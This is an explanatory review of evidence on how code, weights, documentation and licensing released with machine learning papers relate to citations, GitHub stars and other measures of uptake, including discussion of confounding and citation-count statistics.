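# Code release, documentation and usability as predictors of machine learning research uptake

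## What is released with a paper, and how its uptake is measured

A machine learning method is a procedure for building or running a computer model that learns from data, such as a way to fine-tune a language model or find objects in a photograph. Researchers usually introduce a method in a conference paper. Some also publish the program they wrote, the data they used and the model they trained. Others publish only the text, which is called a paper-only release. Uptake is the use of a method, in research or in products, by people other than its authors. It also varies widely, from thousands of projects for some methods to none for many others.

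Researchers have done a small amount of empirical work on whether what is released with a paper predicts its uptake. They have counted citations, tried to rerun published experiments, tested how programmers cope with good and bad documentation, and asked companies what they use. Comparing their findings requires knowing what each group counted as a release and what it counted as use.

### The contents of a release

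Every release includes the text of the paper. A reader with only the text must write the whole program, and the text rarely gives enough detail to do so without guessing. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) point out in *Position* that page limits push implementation details out of papers, so some appear only in the code. Pseudocode, a semi-formal outline of the algorithm, removes some of the guesswork about what happens in which order, but the reader still has to write the program.

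Code for a trained model consists of inference code, which runs the model on new inputs, and training code, which produces the model from data. The training code contains many small choices that a paper may leave out, such as how fast the model learns and how the authors cleaned the data. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, note that a team without the experimental settings has to search for them, which takes time and computing power. Without the authors' dataset and its split into training and test examples, a team also has to search for data that gives comparable results.

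Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and releasing them lets others use the model without training it themselves. Some authors release weights and inference code but withhold the training code. Users can then run the model but can hardly tell what data and training scheme produced it. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe this partial release as the usual compromise for companies.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published results, sorts papers by how much work is left for whoever reproduces them. "Run" papers come with code, data and weights, "Retrain" papers lack weights, and "Reimplement" papers lack code. For each of the 100 papers in the test, the team estimated the least computing time an experiment would need to establish the main claim. The average is about 4 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-center chip, for Run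 papers and about 12 hours for Retrain papers. At the $2 an hour that the team assumes, the difference is about $15. The team capped the experiments at 96 hours, and a large language model costs far more to train. But for many academic methods, the main benefit of having the weights is avoiding the work of getting somebody else's training run to succeed, rather than saving money.

Research code is often a set of scripts that ran on the authors' machines with whatever software versions they had. An installable package lets other people fetch the code and its dependencies with one command, then call it from another program. Once the maintainers of a standard library such as PyTorch or Transformers have added a method, people who already use the library can often switch to the method by changing a few lines, and the maintainers take over maintaining it.

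### The decision to try a method

Consider an engineer who has read about a method and wonders whether to try it. In a simple model of that decision, trying it makes sense if

p × B > R + L + I + K

Here p is the chance that the method works on the engineer's own problem, and B is the benefit if it does. On the other side is the work needed to rebuild whatever the authors did not release (R), learn to use the result (L), integrate it into an existing system (I) and clear it legally (K).

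Releasing code can make a method worth trying, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a working method is worth 20 days of the engineer's time. From the paper alone, p is 0.4, so the expected benefit is 8 days. Rebuilding the method takes 10 days, learning it 2 and integrating it 3, for a total of 15, so the engineer doesn't try it. If the authors publish an official implementation, that is, their own code, rebuilding falls to 1 day and a license check adds 1, so the total is 7 days. The chance of success rises to 0.7 because the engineer no longer risks a mistake in the rebuilding. The expected benefit is then 14 days, and the same method is worth trying.

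| Term | What in a release changes it |
|---|---|
| p, chance that it works | Training code, which holds details missing from the text; data and weights, which let a user check the reported result first |
| B, benefit | Nothing directly, though published test results help a user to estimate it |
| R, rebuilding | Pseudocode, inference code, training code, data, weights |
| L, learning | README (the file that visitors to a code repository see first), worked examples, a familiar programming interface |
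| I, integration | Installable package, support in a standard library |
| K, legal clearance | Licenses, which may differ for code, weights and data |

Official code does not bring p to 1. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that it may differ from the method in the paper, omit a processing step that raised the reported scores, or need more hardware than the user has.

The terms on the right-hand side add up, so a single large one is enough to stop a user. A company cannot use even a well-documented package if the license forbids commercial use. But a very large benefit B can outweigh all of those terms, and people will then rebuild a method without its authors' help. A good release should therefore matter most for methods of moderate benefit.

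A user who can test a method before integrating it does the integration work only if the test succeeds, so the expected integration effort falls from I to p × I, where p is the probability of success. Weights and inference code make such a test easy to run.

The model also shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. Authors who expect a large benefit B have more reason to spend weeks on packaging. The expected benefit is then a confounder because it raises both the quality of the release and its uptake, so the two would be correlated even if packaging had no effect on uptake.

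### Measures of uptake

Citations are the most widely available measure, since any paper can receive them. But a paper that cites a method may build on it, compare another method against it or only list it as related work. Companies that put a method into a product seldom write a paper about it, so citations miss most commercial use. Citations also don't track whether a method is sound. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention a study of retracted AI papers, some of which received up to eight times more citations after retraction.

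Most public research code is on GitHub, a website that hosts code repositories. Users can star a repository with one click to bookmark it or show approval. Hicsonmez and colleagues rejected stars as a measure because some repositories with thousands of stars contain no code, only an introduction to a paper. A fork is a user's own copy of a repository on GitHub. Forking takes slightly more intent than starring, but many people never touch their fork again, and others download the code without forking it.

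Download counts come closer to measuring use, but they can overstate or understate it. Automated test systems may download the same package many times a day, while a company may download it once and serve it to all its staff from an internal copy. Scripts also download weights that nobody chose. The code for SharpZO, a method for adapting models that link images and text, automatically downloads OpenAI's CLIP model, so people who chose SharpZO also add to CLIP's download count.

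Dependent packages, meaning other public packages that need this one in order to run, are better evidence because a programmer had to declare the dependency and rely on it. The count leaves out private code and code that people copied by hand. Hicsonmez and colleagues used a related measure, looking for repositories that acknowledge earlier ones. The most acknowledged 20% received 81.5% of all acknowledgments, so acknowledged reuse is very uneven.

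Reports of production use, such as interviews or posts on a company's engineering blog, are the most direct evidence that companies use a method commercially. But companies choose what to disclose, so nobody knows how many use a method without reporting it.

A paper released without code has no repository stars or package downloads to count. Unless a third party has implemented its method, its uptake can be compared with that of a paper with code only through citations and reports of use. Hicsonmez and colleagues compared citations and found that papers with code had, on average, more than twice as many as papers without.

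### How many papers share code

The longest series comes from Coakley and colleagues, who used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers from five AI conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS). Among the empirical papers, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. A paper counted as having open code if its text mentioned a link to the code. The team did not test the links or include supplementary files. In a check of 160 papers, the model classified 81 as having open code and human readers classified 74, so the 69% is probably a few points too high.

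Hicsonmez and colleagues tested the code links in papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer vision conferences CVPR and ICCV from 2021 to 2025. They downloaded each repository they could reach and had a small language model inspect the contents. For the 2024 editions of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the model found a likely code link in 84% of papers. The download succeeded for 62% of papers, the repository held training or test code for 49%, and it included weights for 20%. Some of the links lost along the way had never led to the paper's own code, and some repositories contained little beyond a README.

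Paper2Code, which presents a system that writes code from papers, had found a share of about 20% for the same three conferences in the same year, but it looked for GitHub links only in the abstracts. The share of papers with code is therefore about 20% or 49%, depending on where one looks. Coakley and colleagues' 69% comes from a looser test than the 49%, applied to a partly different set of conferences and excluding theoretical papers.

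Hicsonmez and colleagues also report that code sharing fell markedly in 2025 at all five of their conferences. Dividing the counts in their tables by the number of papers they downloaded gives a more mixed result. The table compares 2025 with each conference's previous edition, which for ICCV is 2023 because it meets every other year.

| Conference | Training or test code | Training code | Weights |
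|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46% → 44% | 43% → 39% | 29% → 26% |
| ICCV | 48% → 41% | 46% → 35% | 30% → 25% |
| ICLR | 53% → 53% | 49% → 47% | 22% → 23% |
| ICML | 44% → 44% | 41% → 39% | 16% → 16% |
| NeurIPS | 51% → 49% | 47% → 36% | 21% → 17% |

Training code became rarer everywhere, but the share of papers with code of any kind held steady at ICLR and ICML. Part of the fall may also be temporary. The team collected its citation data in January 2026, weeks after NeurIPS 2025, and if it downloaded the repositories at about the same time, it would have counted authors who publish their code late as not sharing. At NeurIPS, the share of likely code links that failed to download also rose from 25% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, which could mean that more links were dead or that the model picked more wrong ones. None of this conflicts with the rise that Coakley and colleagues found, since their data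 stop in 2024.

Salunkhe and colleagues report much higher rates of code release for NeurIPS 2025. They used an AI agent to classify 687 papers, and it placed 33% in the Run group, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. The rest were not empirical or depended on material that outsiders could not get. At least 77% therefore had code, whereas Hicsonmez and colleagues counted 49% for the same conference and year.

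Several differences push in that direction. Salunkhe and colleagues drew their sample from papers that also appeared on the preprint server arXiv, and they kept only the 687 of 1,000 that the classifier could fully verify. The classifier could search GitHub and open the supplementary files, where some authors leave their code. It also applied a loose standard for weights, counting SharpZO as having them because the CLIP model it starts from is public. That is reasonable for a user, who needs nothing else to begin, but it makes the 33% a poor estimate of how many authors release their own weights. A reader should expect about half of recent papers to have a public repository that can be downloaded and contains code.

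Many studies of code sharing avoided this search by taking their links from Papers with Code, a website that matched papers to repositories and ranked methods by their test results. Its owner, Meta, closed it in July 2025, according to *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, a page on CodeSOTA, a site that offers itself as a replacement. In *Paper With Code Redirects to GitHub*, a forum user, cqsyf, wrote at the time that the address had begun sending visitors to GitHub without official notice.

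Hugging Face, which runs a large public hub for trained models, revived Papers with Code in May 2026. One aim is to help people find the code and other material that belong to a paper (Rogge, 2026, *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*). AI now fills in the repository link when somebody submits a paper (Rogge, 2026, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*), so the new links may not be comparable with the old ones. The last public copy of the old links dates from 28 July 2025, and studies that rely on it cannot cover anything later.

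## Citation counts of papers with and without code

Hicsonmez and colleagues took citation counts for their 55,377 papers from Semantic Scholar, a public index of research. They describe no adjustment for a paper's age, topic or authors, and present the twofold gap in mean citations between papers with and without code as a correlation. Researchers in neighboring fields have made the same comparison, some with many adjustments, and their estimates range from no difference to twice as many citations for papers with code.

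### Comparisons without controls

A few famous papers can raise a mean a lot, so a median is often a better guide to the typical paper. *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (Bonneel, Coeurjolly and colleagues, 2020) looked for software for 374 papers from the 2014, 2016 and 2018 editions of SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference, and found it for 151, including 18 with only a compiled program. Among the 2014 papers, which had had the longest time to collect citations, the median citation count was 67 with software and 43 without. The 56% difference is based on 37 papers with software and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

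Topic could explain some of the citation gap between papers with and without code. Authors released software for 58% of the papers on image processing but 17% of those on fabrication, which covers 3D printing and similar work. If image processing papers also attract more citations, the gap would appear even if nobody used the software. Bonneel and colleagues note that Vandewalle found a larger gap within image processing alone, where papers with code had about twice as many citations as those without.

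*What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) compares the citation counts of papers with and without code from the same year at NeurIPS and at the leading conferences in robotics (ICRA) and control theory (CDC), from 2016 to 2021. At NeurIPS, the median paper with code had at least as many citations as the median paper without it in every year, and the most cited 1% of papers from 2016 to 2020 all had code. Medians were also usually higher with code at the other two conferences, but even in years when code was more common, only about 5% of the robotics papers and 3% of the control papers had it, which is too few to conclude much.

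Two features of this study could exaggerate the gap. When the team found no GitHub link in a NeurIPS paper, it looked the title up on Papers with Code, which also listed third-party implementations. Popular papers attract such implementations, so in some cases the citations may have led to the code. The team also reports that highly cited NeurIPS papers with code keep gaining citations six years after publication, while those without code slow down after four. But it counted citations only once, in August 2022, so it was comparing different papers at each age, and the apparent growth may just reflect a difference between the 2016 and 2018 conferences.

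### An example of confounding

Papers with code can average more citations than papers without it even when code has no effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 papers from well-known groups receive 60 citations each and 1,000 papers from other groups receive 15 each, whether or not they have code. If the well-known groups share code for 80% of their papers and the others for 40%, papers with code average 45 citations and papers without code average about 26.

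| | With code | Without code | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known groups | 800 papers | 200 papers | 60 |
| Other groups | 400 papers | 600 papers | 15 |
| Average citations | 45 | 26 | |

Suppose one group of 1,000 papers averages 60 citations and another group of 1,000 averages 15, whether or not the papers have code. If 800 papers in the first group and 400 in the second release code, papers with code average (800 × 60 + 400 × 15) / 1,200 = 45 citations, and the rest average (200 × 60 + 600 × 15) / 800 = 26.25. Papers with code are cited 71% more, entirely because the more-cited group releases code more often.

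In *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers from 2014 to 2018*, Heller, Rickman and colleagues (2019) asked whether medical imaging papers that use public data receive more citations. Code release was a possible confounder. To control for it, they sorted 500 papers into four groups by whether the code was public and whether the text was free to read, compared citations within each group, and averaged the four ratios. Papers using public data had 61% more citations per year, but the team made no causal claim because they had no measure of author reputation.

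Such a comparison removes only as much confounding as the analyst can measure. Suppose that in the invented example the analyst has to guess which research groups are well known, and mislabels 20% of the papers in each category. Among the papers labeled "well known", those with code average 55 citations and those without average 41, an advantage of 35%. Among the rest, the averages are 30 and 18, an advantage of 63%. Code has no effect in this example, but a large advantage remains even after the analyst controls for reputation. Real measures of reputation, such as counts of an author's past citations, are also rough, so an advantage that remains after controlling for them is weaker evidence of an effect of code than it appears.

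### The statistical model

Sorting papers into groups works for two or three confounders, but with more, some groups become too small. Regression can handle more confounders, estimating how citations vary with each factor while the others stay fixed. It also requires an assumption about how widely citation counts scatter around their expected value, and the usual one for counts, the Poisson distribution, fits citations very badly.

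A Poisson distribution has one parameter, the expected count μ, which is also its variance. It would suit citation counts if similar papers all had the same expected count and each citation arrived independently of the others. But a few papers receive far more citations than most, partly because people find papers through other papers' reference lists.

*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) shows that citation counts can vary far more than a Poisson model assumes. In a set of papers from replication projects in psychology, economics and social science, the mean was 438 citations and the variance 504,639, more than 1,100 times the mean. Under a Poisson distribution with that mean, the standard deviation would be about 21 (√438), and nearly every paper would have between 395 and 480 citations. The actual standard deviation is about 710. If the factors in a Poisson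 regression explain little of this variation, its standard errors are about 34 times too small (√1,152), and a chance difference between two groups of papers can appear highly statistically significant.

A negative binomial distribution has a second parameter, φ, which lets the variance exceed the mean:

variance = μ + μ² / φ

A small φ means wide scatter, and as φ grows the distribution approaches a Poisson. The figures above imply a φ of about 0.38.

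Raff checked a claim by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), who had used a Poisson model and concluded that papers that fail to replicate receive more citations. None of Raff's reruns supported this, but even with a negative binomial model, the result depended on the source of the citation counts. Raff found a strong relationship between replication and citations using Semantic Scholar's counts but none using Google Scholar's, although the two sources agree closely on individual papers. Raff traced the instability to pooling fields with different citation habits, which is the same problem as pooling well-known and other groups in the example.

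Raff therefore gave each field its own baseline and modeled citations year by year. In simplified form, the expected citations of paper i in year t are

μ(i, t) = μ(i) × b^max(t − s, 0)

Here μ(i) is the paper's base rate, which depends on features such as whether it has code. The growth factor b is above 1 for papers that gain readers and below 1 for papers that lose them, and s is the number of years before the growth or decline begins. The model also includes an extra probability of zero citations, since some papers go unnoticed for years before they become popular.

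Raff fitted a single-field version of this model to machine learning papers that he had earlier tried to reproduce. Papers with public code had higher citation rates, as did papers he had managed to reproduce. The model included both features, so reproducibility alone does not explain the link between code and citations. But he had chosen many of the papers out of personal interest, and some of the other results are hard to interpret. For example, papers with more tables also had higher citation rates, and Raff can only guess why.

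### Computer systems papers

Frachtenberg (2022), in *Research artifacts and citations in computer systems papers*, adjusted for many more factors. The study covered 2,439 papers from 56 conferences held in 2017, on subjects such as operating systems, databases and networks. Frachtenberg searched by hand for each paper's artifacts, which were mostly software but sometimes data or benchmark files, and counted citations 42 months after each conference opened. Papers with artifacts averaged 50.7 citations (median 25), and those without averaged 29.1 (median 13).

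The regression used the logarithm of citations, which handles their wide spread differently from a negative binomial model. With no controls, having an artifact was associated with 81% more citations. Controlling for features of the paper, including its length, its number of authors and references, and how soon a free copy appeared online, reduced the advantage to 42%. Allowing each conference its own baseline reduced it to 34%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 48%. More than half of the original advantage therefore came from other differences between the papers.

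Frachtenberg argues that the remaining advantage could well be causal, partly because authors release artifacts when they publish and the citations come later. But that order is uncertain for some papers. Frachtenberg found the artifacts for 102 papers only by searching the web, because the papers contained no link. These papers averaged 71 citations, against 47 for papers that linked to their artifacts. Some of these authors may have released their code after the paper became popular, and the code of a well-known system is also easier to find.

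### Weak and null results in other sciences

In astrophysics, papers with code have a citation advantage only after adjustment for other factors. Joshi and Croft (2026), in *Open Science in Astrophysics*, analyzed 53,194 papers published between January 2021 and April 2025, of which only 337 had a GitHub link in NASA's index of the literature. The median was 3 citations for papers with code and 5 for the rest. With controls for paper age, number of authors, length, grants, subfield, open data and free access to the text, papers with code had 16% more citations. The standard error implies a range of about 5% to 27%.

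Joshi and Croft attribute the reversal to age, since the papers with code were 1.8 years old on average and the others 2.4. In their model, each additional year is associated with about 45% more citations, so being 0.6 years younger lowers a paper's expected count by about a fifth. That is not quite enough to reduce a median of 5 to 3, so other controls must have contributed. An estimate that changes sign after adjustment depends heavily on having the right controls, and theirs did not include the journal. However, they counted papers as lacking code if it was shared somewhere other than GitHub, and such misclassification tends to hide any citation advantage from sharing code.

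*An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2024) found no significant citation advantage for sharing code in a much larger sample of code-sharing papers. The study covered 121,999 articles from 2018 to 2023, of which 14,609 had shared code. About 85% of all the articles came from PLOS, whose journals are mostly in biology and medicine. The controls included publication date, field, number of authors and references, and the authors' average h-index, a measure of how much they have published and how often others cite it. Posting a preprint was associated with 20.2% more citations, and putting data in a public repository with 4.3% more.

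The coefficient for code in this study looks noisy because the model has one term for sharing code and another for where the code is. All but 53 of the code-sharing papers have a recorded location, so the two terms have to be added together. For code shared online the sum is 0.099 − 0.110 = −0.011, or about 1% fewer citations. For code in supplementary files it is about 5% fewer. With 11,221 papers in the online group, the margin of error on the online estimate should be no more than a few percentage points, so an advantage as large as the one in computer systems is very unlikely among these articles.

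The way citations were measured may hide part of any advantage for papers with code. Colavizza and colleagues and Joshi and Croft both added one to each citation count before taking the logarithm, so that papers with no citations could stay in the analysis. Heller and colleagues object that this kind of model understates effects when many papers have few citations. A paper that goes from 1 citation to 2 has doubled its count, but adding one makes this a rise from 2 to 3, or 50%. The median PLOS article in the sample had 2 citations, so the distortion could be large, although it would shrink an advantage without removing it.

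The difference is more likely due to field. Colavizza and colleagues suggest that outside computer science, people who reuse code may cite the code itself and not the article. A biologist's analysis script is also less likely to be useful to others than an implementation of a new method. But when the team ran its model on only the 7,704 articles in information and computing sciences, it again found no significant advantage for code. Most machine learning researchers publish outside PLOS, so the result is weak evidence about NeurIPS papers, but it is evidence against a general rule that papers with code get more citations. PLOS promotes open science, funded the study and employed three of its authors, so a null result was against their interests.

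### Three explanations and their tests

Code may raise citations because people who use it to build on a method or compare their own against it then cite the paper. Code may also be a sign of quality, either because readers trust a paper more when they can inspect the code or because authors are more willing to share work they are confident in. Finally, strong teams may share code more often, since a team with a famous leader and plenty of staff can spare someone to clean it up, and its papers would be widely read anyway.

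The studies differ in how far they can separate these explanations.

| Study | Citation advantage | Age of paper | Topic | Conference or journal | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | Over 100% (means) | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Bonneel and colleagues | 56% (medians, 2014) | Same year | Not controlled | Same conference | Not controlled |
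| Frachtenberg | 34% | Same age | Only through conference | Controlled | Tested, little change |
| Joshi and Croft | 16% | Controlled | Subfield | Not controlled | Number of authors, grants |
| Colavizza and colleagues | None | Controlled | Field | Only whether PLOS or PLOS ONE | Number of authors, h-index |

Papers with code might be cited more because stronger teams write them. Frachtenberg controlled for the authors' h-index, past publications, country and gender, and for whether they worked at a leading university or company, and the results hardly changed. Joshi and Croft found that papers with five or more grants shared code about twice as often as papers with none, but controlling for grants changed their estimates by less than 10%. Team strength therefore seems to explain little of the advantage, although these measures of it are rough. A better test would compare papers with and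 without code by the same team, which none of these studies did.

Quality is harder to control for. Raff's test of whether he could reproduce a paper is the most direct measure in any of the studies, and papers with code still had more citations after controlling for it. Frachtenberg could use only awards and the choice of conference as measures of quality. Award-winning papers were more likely to have artifacts (39.5%, against 27.1% for the rest), but awards made almost no difference in the final model. The conference mattered more, since papers with artifacts tended to appear at more selective conferences.

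None of these controls can separate the effect of people using the code from the impression it makes on readers. Comparing papers by whether people can get the code is more useful for that. Frachtenberg found 47 papers whose authors had promised an artifact that never appeared, and they had fewer citations than papers whose artifacts were released. Papers whose artifacts had since gone offline also had fewer citations than those whose artifacts were still available. Both results are consistent with people using the code, although authors may also take better care of code that belongs to a successful paper.

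Other findings fit less well with the idea that code release raises citations because people reuse the code. Most of the source code repositories in Frachtenberg's sample had no code changes, forks or reported problems after publication. People can download code without leaving such traces, but widespread reuse would normally leave some. Papers with a badge showing that a committee had evaluated their artifacts also had fewer citations than other papers with artifacts, although working code should have attracted more. Only a few conferences awarded these badges, so the difference may be due to the subjects those conferences cover.

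A small number of heavily used repositories may produce most of the effect, which would reconcile these findings. Hicsonmez and colleagues found reuse concentrated in this way. If this explanation is right, the average advantage would be a poor forecast for an author deciding whether to release code, because most authors would gain little.

### Changes over time and changes in policy

Comparing a paper's citations before and after its code is released avoids many of these problems, because the text and the team stay the same. Colavizza and colleagues cite one earlier study of this kind, in which monthly citations rose after the authors made their repositories public. However, authors may publish their code because interest in the paper is already growing.

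When a journal begins to require sharing, authors who would have kept their materials private must release them, whatever the quality of the paper or the strength of the team. Researchers can then compare citations before and after the change with those at similar journals that kept their rules. This is a natural experiment because the timing of the policy has little to do with any single paper, even though nobody assigned it at random. Colavizza and colleagues also cite earlier work linking journal policies that require data sharing to higher citations. That is indirect evidence for machine learning, since datasets and programs are useful to different people. Joshi and Croft point to a similar result for free access to a paper's text, where Gargouri and colleagues (2010) found a citation advantage even after accounting for whether authors were required to provide it.

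NeurIPS may offer such a test for code. In 2019 it began a reproducibility program that encouraged authors to submit code, and Zhou and colleagues found that the share of papers with code rose sharply that year, to more than 60%. They did not use the change to estimate an effect on citations. Such an estimate would have to use the average citation count of all NeurIPS papers rather than the gap between those with and without code, because the policy changes which papers are in each group. In the invented example, where code has no effect, a rule that made everyone share would leave the overall average at 37.5 citations. If code does bring citations, the average should rise relative to similar conferences that did not change their policy.

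Even that test could miss a real benefit to individual authors. Researchers choose which methods to build on and compare against, so a paper with code may get citations that would otherwise have gone to a competing paper without it. Once both papers have code, neither has this advantage, and the average citation count may barely change.

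## Repository features that go with stars and citations

Studies that compare papers with and without code treat all code releases alike, although one repository may hold a few unexplained scripts while another holds an installable package with model weights and examples. Several teams have therefore compared repositories directly. Most measured success by GitHub stars, which reflect attention rather than use.

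### Popular and unpopular repositories

Fan, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes a Popular Academic AI Repository?*, began with a public list of 1,448 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and three computer vision conferences between 2015 and 2018. The team removed 299 repositories that the papers' authors had not written and downloaded the other 1,149 in April 2019. It labeled the top 20% by stars as popular (at least 154 stars) and the bottom 70% as unpopular (at most 99), and left out the middle 10% so that the groups clearly differed.

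The team then recorded 21 features that authors can control. Seven describe the code, four describe how easy the results are to reproduce, and ten describe the documentation, mainly the README. For the 19 features that are counts or yes/no answers, the team calculated Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random popular repository scores higher than a random unpopular one, minus the chance that it scores lower. A delta of 0 means no overall difference, and 1 means every popular repository scores higher than every unpopular one. For a yes/no feature, delta equals the difference between the two percentages, so the 0.30 for licenses means popular repositories were 30 percentage points more likely to have one.

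All 19 features differed by a statistically significant amount, but for eight of them the difference was negligible (a delta below 0.147). These are the other 11:

| Feature | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|
| Lists in the README | 0.38 |
| Images in the README | 0.36 |
| Blocks of code in the README | 0.35 |
| Links to other GitHub repositories in the README | 0.31 |
| License | 0.30 |
| Code snippets within README sentences | 0.30 |
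| Pretrained model | 0.28 |
| Folders at the top level | 0.27 |
| Shell scripts, which run a series of commands | 0.24 |
| Code files | 0.22 |
| Lines of code | 0.21 |

Sharing data had a delta of only 0.10, perhaps because the measure was loose. Any repository with a folder that had "data" in its name counted as sharing data.

The remaining two features were the programming language and the machine learning framework. Popular repositories used PyTorch more often than unpopular ones (26% against 14%). The README named no framework in 24% of unpopular repositories and 5% of popular ones.

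Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell popular repositories from unpopular ones using 18 of the features. Given one of each, it would rate the popular one higher about 79% of the time. The team measured how much the classifier relied on each feature by shuffling that feature's values and counting the extra mistakes. Links to other repositories and images in the README mattered most, followed by having a license, whether or not it allowed commercial use. Pretrained models came in the fifth of six importance groups, even though popular repositories offered them much more often. This is probably because repositories with weights also tend to have good READMEs, so the weights add little information.

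These repositories had unusually many stars. Only 178 of the 1,149 had fewer than 10, whereas *Analyzing the GitHub Repositories of Research Papers* (Färber, 2020) found that nearly all of 2,955 repositories linked from computer science papers had 10 or fewer. The features that distinguish repositories with 500 stars from those with 50 may not be the ones that help a repository get its first ten users.

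### The completeness checklist

In April 2020, Papers with Code published a checklist of five things a research repository should contain: a list of the software it depends on, training code, evaluation code, pretrained models, and a README with a table of results and the commands that produce them. Papers with Code's *Tips for Publishing Research Code* (2020) includes the data behind the list, which cover a random quarter of the official repositories for NeurIPS 2019 papers, each checked by hand for the five items. Among the 200 repositories written in Python, stars rise steadily with the number of items.

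| Items present | Repositories | Median stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 17 | 5 |
| 2 | 41 | 15 |
| 3 | 72 | 19 |
| 4 | 42 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 18 | 196.5 |

Papers with Code also gives a mean of 2,664 stars for repositories with all five items, but two of the 18 repositories inflate it. One is PyTorch, with 36,549 stars, which is in the sample because its developers presented it in a NeurIPS paper. The other, with 7,657 stars, is a shared repository for many of Google's research projects. Without those two, the mean falls to 235 and the median to 152.

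Most of the increase comes at the fourth and fifth items. Repositories with three items usually have training code, evaluation code and a list of dependencies, but lack pretrained models and a results table. The 48 Python repositories with pretrained models have a median of 114 stars, and the 152 without have a median of 15. The median is 88 for repositories with a results table and 15 for those without. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern for pretrained models in older papers, so this is probably not specific to one conference.

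However, the data support the checklist less strongly than they appear to. Papers with Code chose the items partly by looking for features the most popular repositories shared, so some correlation with stars was likely from the start. The analysis also doesn't account for a paper's subject or who wrote it. According to the technology news site DevClass, Papers with Code acknowledged that marketing and the state of the documentation might also affect popularity.

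Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) announced that the checklist had become part of that year's NeurIPS code submission process. In its policy, NeurIPS (2020) encouraged authors to include as many of the five items as possible and expected code for papers with new algorithms, but did not enforce this. The checklist's original website is gone, but the NeurIPS (2026) handbook still refers authors to the checklist for detailed guidance.

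### Whether the features come before the stars

Both studies looked at repositories after people had starred them, so a good README could be a result of popularity. Authors with many users get many questions, and adding the answers to the README saves them time. Fan and colleagues cite Aggarwal and colleagues (2014), who found that popular projects attract more people to work on their documentation.

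Links to other repositories are one of the two most important features in the classifier. They are especially likely to result from a paper's popularity, since some lead to third-party implementations, which popular papers attract.

Outside help with documentation is probably a smaller part of the explanation. Outsiders had proposed changes to only 285 of the 1,149 repositories. But there were fewer than 285 popular repositories, so outsiders could have improved many of them.

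Strong teams are a possible confounder here too, and Fan and colleagues checked one aspect of this, repository ownership. Repositories owned by organizations were popular more often than personal ones (36% against 20%), but the same 11 features separated popular from unpopular repositories within each group, so ownership doesn't explain the pattern. Topic doesn't seem to either, as the subjects of the papers differed very little between popular and unpopular repositories. The comparison of features did not adjust for age, though, and repositories from 2015 had three more years than those from 2018 to collect stars and improve their documentation.

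Researchers could find out fairly easily whether the README features or the stars came first. GitHub repositories keep past versions of each file, so researchers could compare the README from a repository's first week with the stars the repository received later. Neither study did this.

Even if good documentation brings stars, it may not bring citations or use. Some features may also matter for one of these outcomes and not another. Among AI safety benchmarks, working code was associated with more citations, but code style was not.

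### Predicting citations from stars

Papers with many stars tend to have many citations. Fan and colleagues ranked papers from 2015, 2016 and 2017 by stars and by citations, and found a correlation between the two rankings of 0.70 to 0.73 in each year, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Forks, which like stars take only a click and show that someone noticed the repository, correlated with citations about as strongly. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code and take more work, had a much weaker correlation with citations, from 0.33 to 0.41.

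*Open-source code repository attributes predict impact of computer science research* (Bhattarai, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2022) trained a classifier on the growth in a repository's stars to identify papers in the top 10% by citations. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.8, meaning it would rank a random highly cited paper above a random other paper 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *GitScholar*, linking 444,000 repositories to 558,000 AI papers on arXiv. They trained a model to predict a paper's citation count one year after publication. They then applied it to 94,525 papers from June 2024 to June 2025 and checked how many of its predicted top 1,000 were among the 1,000 most cited. The baseline model used each paper's citations so far and its authors' publication records. Adding GitHub activity raised the share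 of correct picks by up to 12 percentage points.

GitHub data improved citation predictions most one to two weeks after publication, when hardly anyone had had time to cite the paper. At that point it was more useful than information about the authors. The benefit shrank as citations accumulated, because early citations are a good guide to later ones.

Across these papers, the correlation between stars and citations was 0.37, about half of what Fan and colleagues found. Part of the gap is due to timing. The team counted every paper's stars on 17 June 2025 but its citations when it was one year old, so the newest papers had almost no time to collect stars. The sample also includes papers without code, which Fan and colleagues left out.

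These predictions can hold even if neither stars nor code causes citations. A researcher who is impressed by a paper may star its repository the same week and cite it six months later. Stars then provide an early count of interested readers. The same researcher might still have cited the paper without a code release.

*GitScholar* is particularly weak evidence about the effect of releasing code, because it counts any repository whose README mentions the paper, including other people's projects and reading lists. A paper released without code can therefore also have strong GitHub activity. The model also doesn't use information about documentation, weights or licenses. Authors can't use its predictions to decide what to release, though readers could use them to choose what to read.

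### Bought stars

Stars can also be bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more repositories, with many of the stars on each arriving within 30 days. The search found about six million suspected fake stars. After excluding repositories that seemed to have received fake stars by accident, the study identified 18,617 that had probably run fake-star campaigns.

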